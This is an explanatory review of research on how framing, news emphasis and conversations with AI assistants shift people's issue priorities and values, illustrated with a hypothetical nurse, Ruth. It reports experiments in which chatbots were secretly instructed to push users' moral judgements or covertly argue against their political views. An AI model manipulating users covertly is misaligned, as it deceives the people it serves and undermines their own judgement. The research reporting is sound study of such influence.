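Christmann and Göhring (2016) returned to open answers in a later experiment, *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. They translated into German the version of the report with several metaphors and analysed answers from 115 students and graduates. About half of them read a report that used a simile, in which crime was "like" a beast or a virus.

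About a quarter of the answers proposed reform and enforcement equally. When Christmann and Göhring left these out, enforcement was more common after "beast" than after "virus" (one-tailed p = 0.034). A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. When they scored the balanced answers as the original researchers had, the difference was no longer significant. They call this a successful replication, but it is weak support for the original finding.

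A metaphor can probably change which remedies people favour, but by less than the first experiments suggested. When people choose from a list of options, recent estimates of the effect are about 4 to 8 points, and they are uncertain. The differences in free-text answers were larger, at 17 and 18 points, as one would expect if the metaphor mainly affects what comes to mind. However, none of these follow-ups repeated the one-word, free-text experiment with a large sample, and first estimates of an effect are often too high.

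The metaphor's effect also looked smaller relative to political party in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's later work. In 2011, they reported that the metaphor made more difference than being a Republican or a Democrat. In their 2015 data, Republicans were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than others to choose enforcement, while the researchers estimated that the metaphor made a difference of 5 to 7 points. A study would need about 660 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 61.0% versus 53.4%.

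In later data, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that about 65% of participants could recall the metaphor, or a close synonym, shortly after choosing a remedy. Those who remembered it were no more likely to choose a matching remedy than those who had forgotten it. Most people had therefore noticed the word, though hardly anyone in the earlier experiments said it had influenced them.

Experiments on other political metaphors have found small effects too. On average, replacing a literal word with a metaphorical one barely changed attitudes (d of about 0.03). The average effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem, was larger (about 0.27), although that estimate comes from fewer studies and is less precise. If the same applies to an assistant's wording, Ruth's beliefs about what causes her exhaustion would change more than her ratings of hospital policy.

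### Rival frames and fading effects

In the crime experiments, each person read one description and answered within minutes. Ruth hears about resilience from the assistant in the evening and about the rota from her colleagues during the shift.

Chong and Druckman studied this kind of competition in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) by giving people different combinations of frames about urban growth and about a hate group's rally, sometimes from one side and sometimes from both. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it. When frames from opposite sides competed, two strong ones tended to offset each other, while a strong one usually prevailed over a weak one.

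By that account, six weeks of hearing about resilience would not be enough to change Ruth's mind if she found the case for staffing stronger. She has good evidence for that case because she works the short-handed nights herself. A user who talks about a problem only with an assistant has no comparable evidence to offset the assistant's framing.

The order and timing of the frames also matter. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman compared people who received opposing messages at the same time with people who received them days or weeks apart. When the messages were spread out, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought more carefully about each message as it arrived had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

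Ruth might therefore give different answers depending on when a researcher asks. She might propose better sleep just after a conversation with the assistant and more nurses just after a night shift. A researcher who asked only once could mistake either answer for a settled view. Asking her on several days and recording what she had been doing beforehand would show how much her answer varies.

These experiments measured attitudes, such as support for the rally, so they do not show how quickly a new way of categorising something fades. It may outlast a change in ratings, as the borrowed ideas did in *Deflecting the Value Compass*.

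### Designers who reframed problems with GPT-4o

The closest study with an AI system tested designers, who often have to find a new way of looking at a client's problem. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) give the example of employees who complain that their building's lifts are too slow. Making the lifts faster would be unsafe, but if the designer treats the frustration of waiting as the real problem, improving the waiting area becomes a possible solution.

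Shin and colleagues recruited 280 people with design experience through crowdsourcing platforms and gave each one of three difficult design problems. They randomly assigned people to work without AI or to use OpenAI's GPT-4o in one of three ways. One AI group received finished frames from the model and could build on them, and another chatted with it however they liked. The third followed a nine-step method by the design researcher Kees Dorst, with the model supplying material along the way. In this method, designers first examine why earlier solutions failed and who is involved, then look for underlying themes that could lead to a new frame.

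Fifteen highly expert participants rated the frames for novelty and usefulness. The researchers had tested everyone's understanding of reframing with a quiz, and they surveyed people about how much control they felt, how much the frames felt like their own, and how helpful the model was.

The frames that people produced with GPT-4o were not significantly more novel or useful than those produced without it. But the model widened the gap between designers. Among people who used it, those who understood reframing better produced more novel frames, while people who worked alone showed no significant gap. Less expert designers also felt less in control when they used the model.

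Shin and colleagues conclude that language models bring no benefit to this task, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They chose the sample size to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small improvement. They also ran the experiment with GPT-4o in August 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced it.

Their ratings measured how good a frame was, not what kind of problem it described. Suppose everyone who used the model had treated the slow lifts as a problem of employees' patience, and everyone who worked alone had treated them as a problem of the building's work schedule. The two groups could still have received the same scores for novelty and usefulness, even though the model had completely changed how people categorised the problem.

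The study also leaves open whether working with the model changed how designers frame problems on their own. Its four hypotheses cover the quality of the frames, people's sense of control and ownership, the perceived helpfulness of the nine-step method, and the role of expertise, all in work done with the model. None covers a later problem that the same person frames without it. A designer could have accepted GPT-4o's view of the lifts and returned to their usual way of thinking with the next client. Researchers could test this by giving the designers a new problem a week later, without AI, and coding what each designer thinks the problem is about.

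## Which issues people call most important after getting news from an assistant

An assistant may change which issues people consider important without changing how they see any one of them. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant for the news every morning, and it mentions rising prices most days but hospitals only about once a fortnight. She may come to regard prices as the country's bigger problem, even if every report is accurate. Researchers call this effect of emphasis agenda-setting. Emphasis framing is similar but stresses some features of a single issue. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the two fields moved closer together as agenda-setting researchers began to study the attributes of issues too.

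About one in seven Americans now gets news from AI chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey covered in RIA Novosti's *Опрос* (2026).

### One hundred undecided voters

In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.

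They also coded the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes, which supplied almost all the political news the town got from the media. They compared how much coverage each of the main issues received with how often voters named it. The correlation was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledge that their correlations do not prove that the coverage shaped the voters' concerns. The Vietnam War gave both editors and voters a reason to care about foreign policy, and editors may have covered what they thought their readers already cared about.

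They did test one rival explanation, that voters mainly notice news about the candidate they prefer. The concerns of the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own candidate or party in 18 of 24 comparisons.

The correlations also describe the voters only as a group. Suppose 60 of 100 voters mention only foreign policy, 40 mention only crime, and the newspapers give 60% of their coverage to foreign policy and 40% to crime. The group matches the newspapers perfectly, although every voter left out one of the two issues. To find out whether an assistant affected Ruth, researchers would have to compare her own answers with what she heard.

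Pollsters often ask a similar question, "What is the most important problem facing the country?", and let people answer in their own words. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Agenda Setting Theory* explains that people typically name the issue most accessible in memory, which is usually the one the news has covered most. This makes the question useful for studying salience. It also does not remind people of staffing, unlike the rating scale on which Ruth gave minimum staffing levels an 80.

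But an issue can come to mind for reasons unrelated to the news. If Ruth's rent goes up, she may answer "housing" whatever news her assistant has given her. She may also answer "prices" because she has just been shopping, even if she considers climate change the most serious problem of the century.

### Four days of altered newscasts

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) dealt with these other influences in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* by randomly choosing the news each participant saw. They paid New Haven area residents $20 to join what they described as a study of how the public evaluates news programmes.

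Participants filled in a questionnaire on the first day. On each of the next four days, they came to an office at Yale University and watched what they believed was a recording of the previous evening's network news. The researchers had inserted real but older stories about one national problem and removed other stories to make room. Participants filled in a second questionnaire 24 hours after the last newscast.

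In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw a total of 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw no stories about defence. The second, in February 1981, had three groups of 14 or 15 people. One group saw 17 minutes on defence, another 15 minutes on pollution, and the third 21 minutes on inflation. The researchers removed stories about the other two problems from each group's newscasts.

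Participants answered four questions about each problem: how important it was, whether the government should do more about it even if taxes had to rise, how much they cared about it and how often they talked about it. The answers added up to a score between 4 and 20. The researchers used people's first scores to predict their second ones and recorded how far each person's second score was above or below the prediction. Someone with a predicted score of 12 who scored 14 would have an adjusted change of +2.

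This table gives the average adjusted changes that Iyengar and colleagues reported:

| Problem | People who saw stories about it | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, first experiment | +0.90 | −0.79 |
| Defence, second experiment | +0.76 | −0.44 and −0.34 |
| Pollution, second experiment | +1.53 | −0.71 and −0.23 |
| Inflation, second experiment | +0.11 | −0.11 and −0.06 |

In the first experiment, defence rose from sixth to second in importance among eight problems for the people who saw the defence stories, and its rank did not change for the others. In the second, pollution rose from fifth to second and defence from sixth to fourth. Inflation was the exception, but it had little room to rise because its average score was already 18.5 out of 20.

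The groups were very small, and the evidence is even weaker than the number of participants suggests, because Iyengar and colleagues randomly assigned whole viewing sessions, not individuals. The people in a session watched together and sometimes chatted. The second experiment had only nine sessions, so one talkative viewer who made everyone else in a session worry about pollution could create what looked like an effect of the news.

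The inserted stories also made arguments about the problems they covered. One suggested that Soviet forces would overwhelm an American deployment in the Persian Gulf. Viewers who then rated defence as more important may have been responding to that argument rather than to the emphasis on defence, and isolating the effect of emphasis would require less alarming stories. However, Iyengar and colleagues found that people who remembered more of the stories did not change their ratings more, which is some evidence that learning did not cause the change.

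*News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder's later book, reports a longer series of experiments with the same general result. Issues became more important to viewers when the news covered them at length.

### The weight an issue gets in a judgement

Iyengar and colleagues also tested whether the news changed the standards people use to evaluate the government, an effect they called priming. Participants rated how well Jimmy Carter had handled each problem as president and how well he had performed overall. If the newscasts made people give more weight to defence, their ratings of Carter on defence should predict their overall ratings more closely.

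In the second experiment, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among those who had not. The figures were 0.63 and 0.42 for pollution, and 0.63 and 0.39 for inflation. All three differences are in the predicted direction, but only the defence difference is statistically significant by a standard test for comparing correlations.

If the inflation result is real, the news changed how people used the issue in judging the president, although their ratings of its importance hardly moved. A researcher studying an assistant could look for the same effect by asking many nurses to rate their hospital on staffing, on emotional support and overall, then checking whether staffing counted for less in the overall ratings of those who had been talking to the assistant. This works only for groups, since one nurse's three ratings don't show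 how much staffing counted in her overall rating. Other studies ask people directly how much weight they give things, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* did with personal values.

In the second experiment, viewers wrote down their reactions to the stories they remembered, and those who raised more objections changed less (a partial correlation of −0.40). One viewer called a story about toxic waste "overdone" because the reporter had no evidence linking the waste to lung disease. People who knew more about politics objected more often. Nobody assigned viewers to object, so the objections may not be what made them harder to influence. They may already have had settled views.

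The design would be easy to adapt to an assistant. The assistant could give each participant a short news summary every morning, with extra items on a randomly chosen issue. All the items could be true. A day after the last summary, participants would answer the open question about the most important problem without the assistant's help. The summaries could continue for weeks, which would be hard to arrange if people had to come to an office to watch television.

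### A week with Google Assistant, Facebook or a news site

For *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025), Resendez and colleagues surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands over seven days in October 2021. They grouped respondents by the channel each already used most for news: 112 used the voice assistant Google Assistant, 126 used Facebook and 114 used the website of the public broadcaster NOS.

Each day's survey asked people to list, in their own words and in rank order, the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important issues in the news. Comparing the two lists can separate noticing a story from considering it a national priority. For example, someone who lists a football match as a big story but not as a national problem has noticed the news without changing their priorities.

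Two trained students coded 3,965 answers, first by topic and then by event. For example, they coded "Ajax" as the topic "sports" and the event "Ajax football game". If everyone had given five answers to each question on all seven days, there would have been 24,640 answers. Either many people skipped days or gave fewer than five answers, or the 3,965 excludes repeated answers.

The researchers measured the coders' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like the kappa in the crime experiments. Alpha ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across topics. It was 0.83 for health, 0.85 for housing, 0.71 for education and 0.67 for events. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.80 are reliable and values between about 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, so the results for events need some caution.

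To measure agreement between participants, Resendez and colleagues each day listed the five issues that people had mentioned most. An answer scored 1 if it was on the list and 0 otherwise. They repeated this with a separate list for each channel, to compare Google Assistant users with one another as well as with everyone else. With two questions, two levels of coding and two kinds of list, they had eight versions of the outcome.

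The researchers expected NOS readers to agree most, because editors choose the same stories for everybody, and Facebook users to agree least, because each sees a different feed. They expected Google Assistant users to fall in between. Instead, Google Assistant users tended to agree less than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Using the assistant was associated with lower agreement in six of the eight versions of the analysis. The estimated chance that an answer would be on the list was between 30% and 60% for all three groups, and the researchers stress that the channels' confidence intervals overlapped.

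Their other three hypotheses also failed. They had predicted that a channel's issues would carry over more strongly to people who trusted the news media in general, trusted that channel, or paid it more attention. Attention mattered significantly more for NOS readers in one version of the outcome, but not in most versions.

Google Assistant users agreed less even about what was in the news, which suggests they were hearing or noticing different stories rather than weighing the same ones differently. Resendez and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have tailored the news to things like the user's location and language.

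People had chosen their own news channels, so the assistant may not have caused any of this. Someone who relied on a smart speaker for news in 2021 was probably unusual in other ways. They may have cared less about national affairs, or worked hours that made it hard to watch the evening bulletin. The researchers adjusted for age, education, political interest and several other characteristics, but could not adjust for everything. People's reports of what media they use can also be biased in ways that create false correlations with their opinions, as *Messages received* (2011) describes. Resendez and colleagues recommend giving the assistant to different types of people and asking them to use it. In survey experiments such as the one in *The News with ChatGPT*, which compared news from GPT-4o with Google News, researchers avoid self-selection by deciding who gets which source.

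Agreement between people is also different from transfer from a source to a person. Suppose one Google Assistant user hears only about a housing shortage and another hears only about a hospital strike. If each names that issue as the country's biggest problem, the assistant has fully set both agendas, but the two people disagree. Thousands of people could also agree that health was the main issue during a pandemic without having heard about it from an assistant. To measure transfer, the researchers would have needed a record of what each person heard, which they suggest collecting in future.

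The score also doesn't reflect how participants ranked their answers. If housing dropped from first to fifth on someone's list over the week, their score would not change as long as housing stayed among the day's most common answers.

The Google Assistant of 2021 mostly played or read out snippets from news outlets. Today's chatbots can combine several reports into one answer, decide how much to say about each, respond to follow-up questions and use whatever users have told them about themselves.

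### What chatbots stressed before Norway's 2025 election

Stefan Geiß (2026) measured what the chatbots themselves emphasized, comparing their answers during the 2025 Norwegian election campaign with search results and news websites in *Communication and Change*. For conventional queries, all three gave similar prominence to the same issues and candidates. The main difference was that the chatbots gave all the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news media concentrated on the largest.

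When a query included personal information, such as an occupation or a political ideology, the chatbots' emphasis shifted significantly towards issues and parties that fitted the query. A nurse who mentioned her job when asking what the election was about might hear more about hospitals than other voters did. For Ruth, this could even bring staffing back to mind. Someone who mentioned their ideology might hear mostly about issues they already cared about. Geiß warns that users and chatbots could together create an entry point to "self-reinforcing spirals of partisan selectivity".

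Geiß also surveyed a small number of voters and concluded that chatbots were having little effect at the time, because few people used them and most of those who did asked conventional questions. The similarity between chatbots, search engines and news sites may not hold in other elections. In an audit of about 4,360 queries before the 2024 European and US elections, Gonçalves-Sá (2026) found that in the United States, Google strongly favoured topics that mattered more to Republican voters. In Europe, search engines mentioned the far right more than its polling, past results or media coverage would explain.

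An answer can also affect what people see as important by leaving things out. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, a Korean article on chatbots and elections, describes a 2026 check by the non-profit States United. The group found no factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, but ChatGPT omitted the list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers to questions about candidates for governor.

Chatbot users choose many of the topics themselves, which the viewers in New Haven could not do. Lee also reports an October 2026 Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they used chatbots to look for information about that year's elections. Of that group, 76% asked where candidates stood on issues and 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere. Someone who asks whether a rumour about a candidate is true already has the topic in mind. But 40% asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote,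 and a chatbot answering that question has to mention some considerations before others.

A chatbot can only stress an issue if it has occasion to mention it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. It had little effect on their political views. An assistant that stressed particular issues might also have little effect if it had few chances to mention them, although it could find more chances in a daily news summary, where it selects stories every morning. The result for political views also doesn't show whether such an assistant would change which issues people call most important.

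### Comparing a user's ranking with an assistant's

Researchers can measure transfer to one person by ranking the issues the assistant stressed, asking the person to rank the same issues and calculating how well the two rankings match. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of issues and d is the difference between an issue's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

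Suppose Ruth ranks five national issues before she starts asking the assistant for the news, and again four weeks later. The researchers rank the same issues by how many items the assistant gave her about each during those weeks:

| Issue | Assistant's emphasis | Ruth before | Ruth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Housing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Crime | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Climate | 4 | 4 | 5 |
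| Health care | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Before, the differences between Ruth's ranks and the assistant's are 2, 0, 2, 0 and −4. Their squares add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 24) / (5 × 24) = −0.2. Afterwards, the differences are 1, −1, 1, 1 and −2, the squares add up to 8, and ρ = 1 − 48 / 120 = 0.6. Her ranking has moved towards the assistant's, and ρ has risen by 0.8.

Some of this change might have happened without the assistant. Suppose Ruth's colleague Dev gets his news from the radio. Over the same four weeks, the match between his ranking and her assistant's rises from 0.1 to 0.5, perhaps because every news outlet covered a jump in food prices. His change of 0.4 suggests that only about half of Ruth's was due to the assistant. One colleague is far too few to show this, so a real study would need a large randomised control group.

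With only five issues, high scores are also common by chance. Of the 120 ways to order five issues, 21 would score 0.6 or more against the assistant's ranking. A longer list would make the score more precise, but people find it hard to rank 15 issues and may arrange the bottom half carelessly.

Spearman's formula gives equal weight to changes at the top and bottom of the list. Starting from a perfect match, swapping the first two issues lowers the score by 0.1, and so does swapping the last two, although we learn more about what Ruth cares about from the first swap. Ranks also don't show how far apart the issues are. In the 100-point task from health research, Ruth's share for health care could fall from 70 to 30 and still rank first.

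A list of issues to rank has the same problem as a rating scale, because it reminds Ruth of health care. If she names the issues herself, she may include one that the assistant never mentioned or leave out one that it mentioned every day. The researchers can then rank every issue that Ruth or the assistant raised, with the missing ones tied for last place, using a version of the formula that allows for ties. If an issue disappears from her list, that is the clearest sign that it no longer comes to mind.

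The assistant's ranking can change too. If Ruth tells it that she is a nurse and it starts giving her more news about hospitals, their rankings will match more closely even if her priorities stay the same, so the example compares both of her rankings with a single ranking of the assistant's emphasis. Even this ranking partly reflects what she chose to ask about, so the researchers should count the issues she raised separately from those the assistant raised first.

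## Value priorities after a conversation with a neutral AI thinking partner

Ruth's question about cutting her hours is partly a question about values. Fewer shifts would give her more time for herself but leave her colleagues even more short-handed. An assistant that refused to tell her what to do would still have to mention some considerations before others, and the order might affect how much weight she gave her own interests.

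In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested whether conversations with a neutral assistant have such an effect. They recruited 200 US adults, who each advised three strangers on real dilemmas from Reddit. One stranger had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where he and his partner liked living. An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law to protect the family's reputation. A 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours from home, although his family relied on him for half the rent and most of the care of a sibling with a learning disability.

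Everyone advised the first stranger without AI. Before advising the second, 150 people discussed that stranger's dilemma with an assistant, 50 each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma on the same screen. Everyone then advised the third stranger without AI. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values after writing each piece of advice. The order of the dilemmas varied from person to person.

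The researchers told the assistants to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, argue for a value or settle the dilemma. The instructions named no values. Every chat opened with the same question about what was worth weighing. Participants then typed freely and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

### Scoring what people put first

The questionnaire is based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. As Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, the theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones far apart. They fall into four groups:

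- openness to change, which covers independence and novelty
- self-enhancement, which covers success and power
- conservation, which covers security, tradition and conformity
- self-transcendence, which covers the welfare of other people and of nature.

The first two groups have a personal focus and the last two a social focus.

The full questionnaire has 57 one-sentence portraits, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". People rate from 1 to 6 how much each portrait is like them. Rahman and colleagues split the portraits into three sets of 19 so nobody saw the same one twice. In a preliminary study with 100 people, scores from each set correlated at 0.88 or more with scores from the whole questionnaire.

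The sets were not quite interchangeable, because average scores for openness and self-enhancement differed between them by up to 0.37 points, about as large as the effects the study found. Each set appeared equally often in every group at every stage, so these differences could not make one group seem to change more than another.

People also use rating scales differently. Someone who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 to everything. The researchers therefore subtracted each person's mean rating from their score for each group of values, a step called centring.

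Psychologists disagree about whether to centre value ratings. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, show that a person's mean rating can be meaningful, since someone with a high mean might care about more things. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, replies that critics rarely consider what goes wrong without centring, and that centring is closely connected to how the theory defines values.

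Suppose Ruth takes part in the study. Between the first and second questionnaires, she raises her ratings of the three portraits about success and power from 3 to 4, and all her other ratings stay the same:

| Values | Portraits | Average before | Average after | Centred before | Centred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.00 | −0.16 |
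| Conservation | 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | +1.00 | +0.84 |

Two more portraits, about humility and about avoiding humiliation, count only towards her mean. She rates both at 3, so her mean rises from 4.00 to 4.16. The study's main outcome is the difference between personal and social focus, weighted by the number of portraits:

score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

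Ruth's score rises by 0.43, from −3/7 − 5/10 = −0.93 before the conversation to −0.16 − 0.34 = −0.50 after it. The score is still negative, so she still puts social values first, but by less than before.

Ruth's centred scores for the other three groups of values each fell by 0.16, although she lowered none of her ratings. Centred scores are relative, so when one rises the others have to fall. The overall score avoids this problem because the mean cancels out when one side is subtracted from the other, so her uncentred averages also give −0.93 and −0.50. The dispute over centring therefore affects the results for the separate groups of values but not the main result.

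Some of Ruth's change might have happened without a chat, so the researchers estimated the effect as a difference between changes:

effect = (chat group after − chat group before) − (control group after − control group before)

If the control group's average rose from −0.40 to −0.30 over the same period, the estimate from Ruth alone would be 0.43 − 0.10 = 0.33. The study used averages of 50 people and adjusted for the dilemma, the set of portraits and the order in which people received them.

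### How far each group moved

All four groups began with a social focus, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three chat groups had moved just past zero to the personal side. This table gives each group's own change since the first questionnaire, worked out approximately from the changes that Rahman and colleagues report for the four groups of values, and their estimate of each assistant's effect:

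| Group | Own change after the chat or text | Own change after the next task | Effect of the chat compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.43 (d = 0.51) |
| Claude | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.38 (d = 0.46) |
| Gemini | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.31 (d = 0.37) |
| Control | +0.1 | +0.2 | – |

The largest effect is the same size as Ruth's invented change, as if everyone who used ChatGPT had rated three of the 19 portraits one point higher than they otherwise would have. Most of the actual change was in self-enhancement, while average ratings of the self-transcendence portraits barely changed. The chats therefore seem to have made success and power more important to people without making them care much less about others.

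By the next task, the chat groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points. They were still 0.2 to 0.3 points above their first scores, but the control group had also risen by about 0.2. Its continuing rise explains about a third of why the effect disappeared. Advising people on one such dilemma after another may gradually move anyone towards a personal focus. If so, the chats might partly have brought forward a change that would have happened anyway.

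With 50 people in each group, these estimates are imprecise. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points either way, so the true effect of Gemini could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.57. The same margin applies after the third dilemma, so the study could have missed a remaining effect of a third of a point. The researchers also compared all three assistants with the same 50-person control group, so the three effects are not independent. If that group moved unusually little, all three effects would look too large.

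The control group also read AI-written text, so the study measures what a conversation adds to reading and provides little evidence about the effect of using AI compared with not using it. The fixed text only restated considerations from the stranger's post, while a live assistant could bring up new ones. People in the chat groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma. The effect might come from the assistant's ideas, the extra time, or having to put one's thoughts into words. A conversation with a friend might have had the same effect.

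### Why a personal focus?

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the change reflects the models' leanings. Earlier audits found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations, who give more weight to autonomy and achievement. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers do not report which considerations the assistants raised. Coding the chats, as agenda-setting researchers code newscasts, would show whether the assistants discussed salary and ambition more than partners and siblings.

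A shift of this size can occur without anyone arguing for it. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change people's values. In one, people familiar with both Western and Chinese culture looked at ten pictures from one of the two cultures. The Western pictures increased the importance they gave to personal values (d = 0.40), and the Chinese pictures increased the importance they gave to social values (d = 0.43).

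The usual explanation is that a picture or a conversation brings certain values to mind, and people then rate those values as more important. This change in salience would matter most while the person is making the decision, even if it were gone by the next day.

Some of the changes covered in the review lasted longer. In one series of experiments, people spent 30 minutes reading about the benefits of helping others, recalling a time they had helped someone, and writing an essay to persuade someone else that helping is important. In one experiment, this raised the importance they gave to self-transcendence (d = 0.53), and another found an effect four weeks later (d = 0.43). Russo and colleagues describe a theory in which a cue changes priorities only briefly unless it recurs or the person consciously thinks the change through. Ruth's six weeks of conversations would provide plenty of repetition,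 but Rahman and colleagues tested only a single session.

### Comparing advice with someone else's conversation

Rahman and colleagues also examined the advice itself. Advice about a job offer will share words such as "salary" and "partner" with any conversation about the same offer, so they used a yoked comparison. They compared each person's advice with the messages that person had received from the assistant, and with the messages another participant had received from the same model about the same dilemma. If the advice is closer to the person's own conversation, neither the topic nor the model's usual style can explain the difference.

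Suppose Ruth's advice contains 40 different content words, not counting words like "the" and "of". If 18 of them appear in her own assistant's messages and 16 in the other person's, the two scores are 18/40 = 0.45 and 16/40 = 0.40, a difference of 0.05. The average differences in the study were 0.065 for ChatGPT, 0.068 for Claude and 0.052 for Gemini, or two to three words in every 40. The advice was also slightly closer in meaning to the person's own conversation, by 0.02 to 0.03 in semantic similarity. The longest run of shared content words averaged about one and a half, so hardly anyone copied whole phrases.

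As in chat logs, some of this resemblance may come from words the participant used before the assistant did. Counting only words the assistant introduced would reduce this problem.

The yoked comparison, like the mismatched pairs in the naming games, also removes whatever an assistant says to everybody, which may be a lot. Each model's replies to different people about the same dilemma had an average semantic similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' messages.

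The researchers made this comparison only for the advice people wrote right after the chat, about the dilemma they had just discussed. They did not test whether borrowed words and ideas appeared in the advice on the third dilemma, so the study does not show that the borrowing outlasted the change in values.

### Moving together without becoming more alike

People can all move in the same direction and still differ from one another as much as before. If three people score −1, 0 and 1 and each gains 0.4, their new scores of −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4 are just as far apart. This is a common shift, because the average has moved. It isn't convergence, which would require the distances between people to shrink. Research on whether AI makes writing more uniform measures convergence, so it could miss a common shift.

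Rahman and colleagues tested for convergence by measuring how much each person's advice differed in meaning from other advice on the same dilemma in the same group. They found no sign that the chats had made people's advice more alike than the fixed text had. But everyone in the control group with the same dilemma read the same passage. If that passage made their advice more alike, advice in the chat groups could have converged just as much without producing a difference between the groups.

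The evidence about values is also limited. Right after the chats, the spread of people's value profiles had not shrunk significantly relative to the control group's, but the study could reliably detect only a change of about a quarter or more. After the third dilemma, the spread had fallen by 8% to 22% in the chat groups and risen by 12% in the control group.

The researchers traced this later difference to how sharply people distinguished between values, not to which values they put first. For example, two people may both put self-transcendence first and self-enhancement last, but one person's scores may range from −1 to 1 and the other's from −0.2 to 0.2. People in the chat groups became more alike in how widely their scores ranged. The reason is unclear because the change appeared only after the average shift had disappeared, and much of the contrast comes from the increase in the control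 group.

Participants' ratings of the assistants did not reliably predict how far their values shifted. The seven ratings, including trust, likeability and answer quality, together explained 7.5% of the variation, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). A company that asked users how much they trusted its assistant would probably learn little about whose priorities had changed. However, each person's shift is the difference between two short questionnaires with different portraits, and this measure is noisy enough that it could hide a modest link between ratings and shifts.

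### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

The assistants in this study had no position to promote, unlike two of the three chatbots in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analysed data from 336 US adults who had discussed defence spending with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. All three chatbots gave the same budget facts, but one appealed to values that favour cuts and another to values that favour increases. Participants who used either of these two moved towards the spending level their chatbot favoured, compared with those who used the neutral chatbot.

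That is a change in attitude, and people's values may not have changed. The researchers also lost 178 of their original 514 participants, some of whom had not completed the required six exchanges. People who disliked what their chatbot said may have been more likely to quit.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.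 Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios again.

These are the average ratings that Teng and colleagues report. Only 26 of the 47 had given any of the persuasive chatbot's scenarios a first rating below 5:

| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
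| None | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot evidently changed people's judgements during the session. How much of the change lasted is less clear, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. Someone who gives an unusually harsh rating one day will probably give a milder one next time. The average for the unrelated chats hides this drift because falling high ratings and rising low ratings offset each other.

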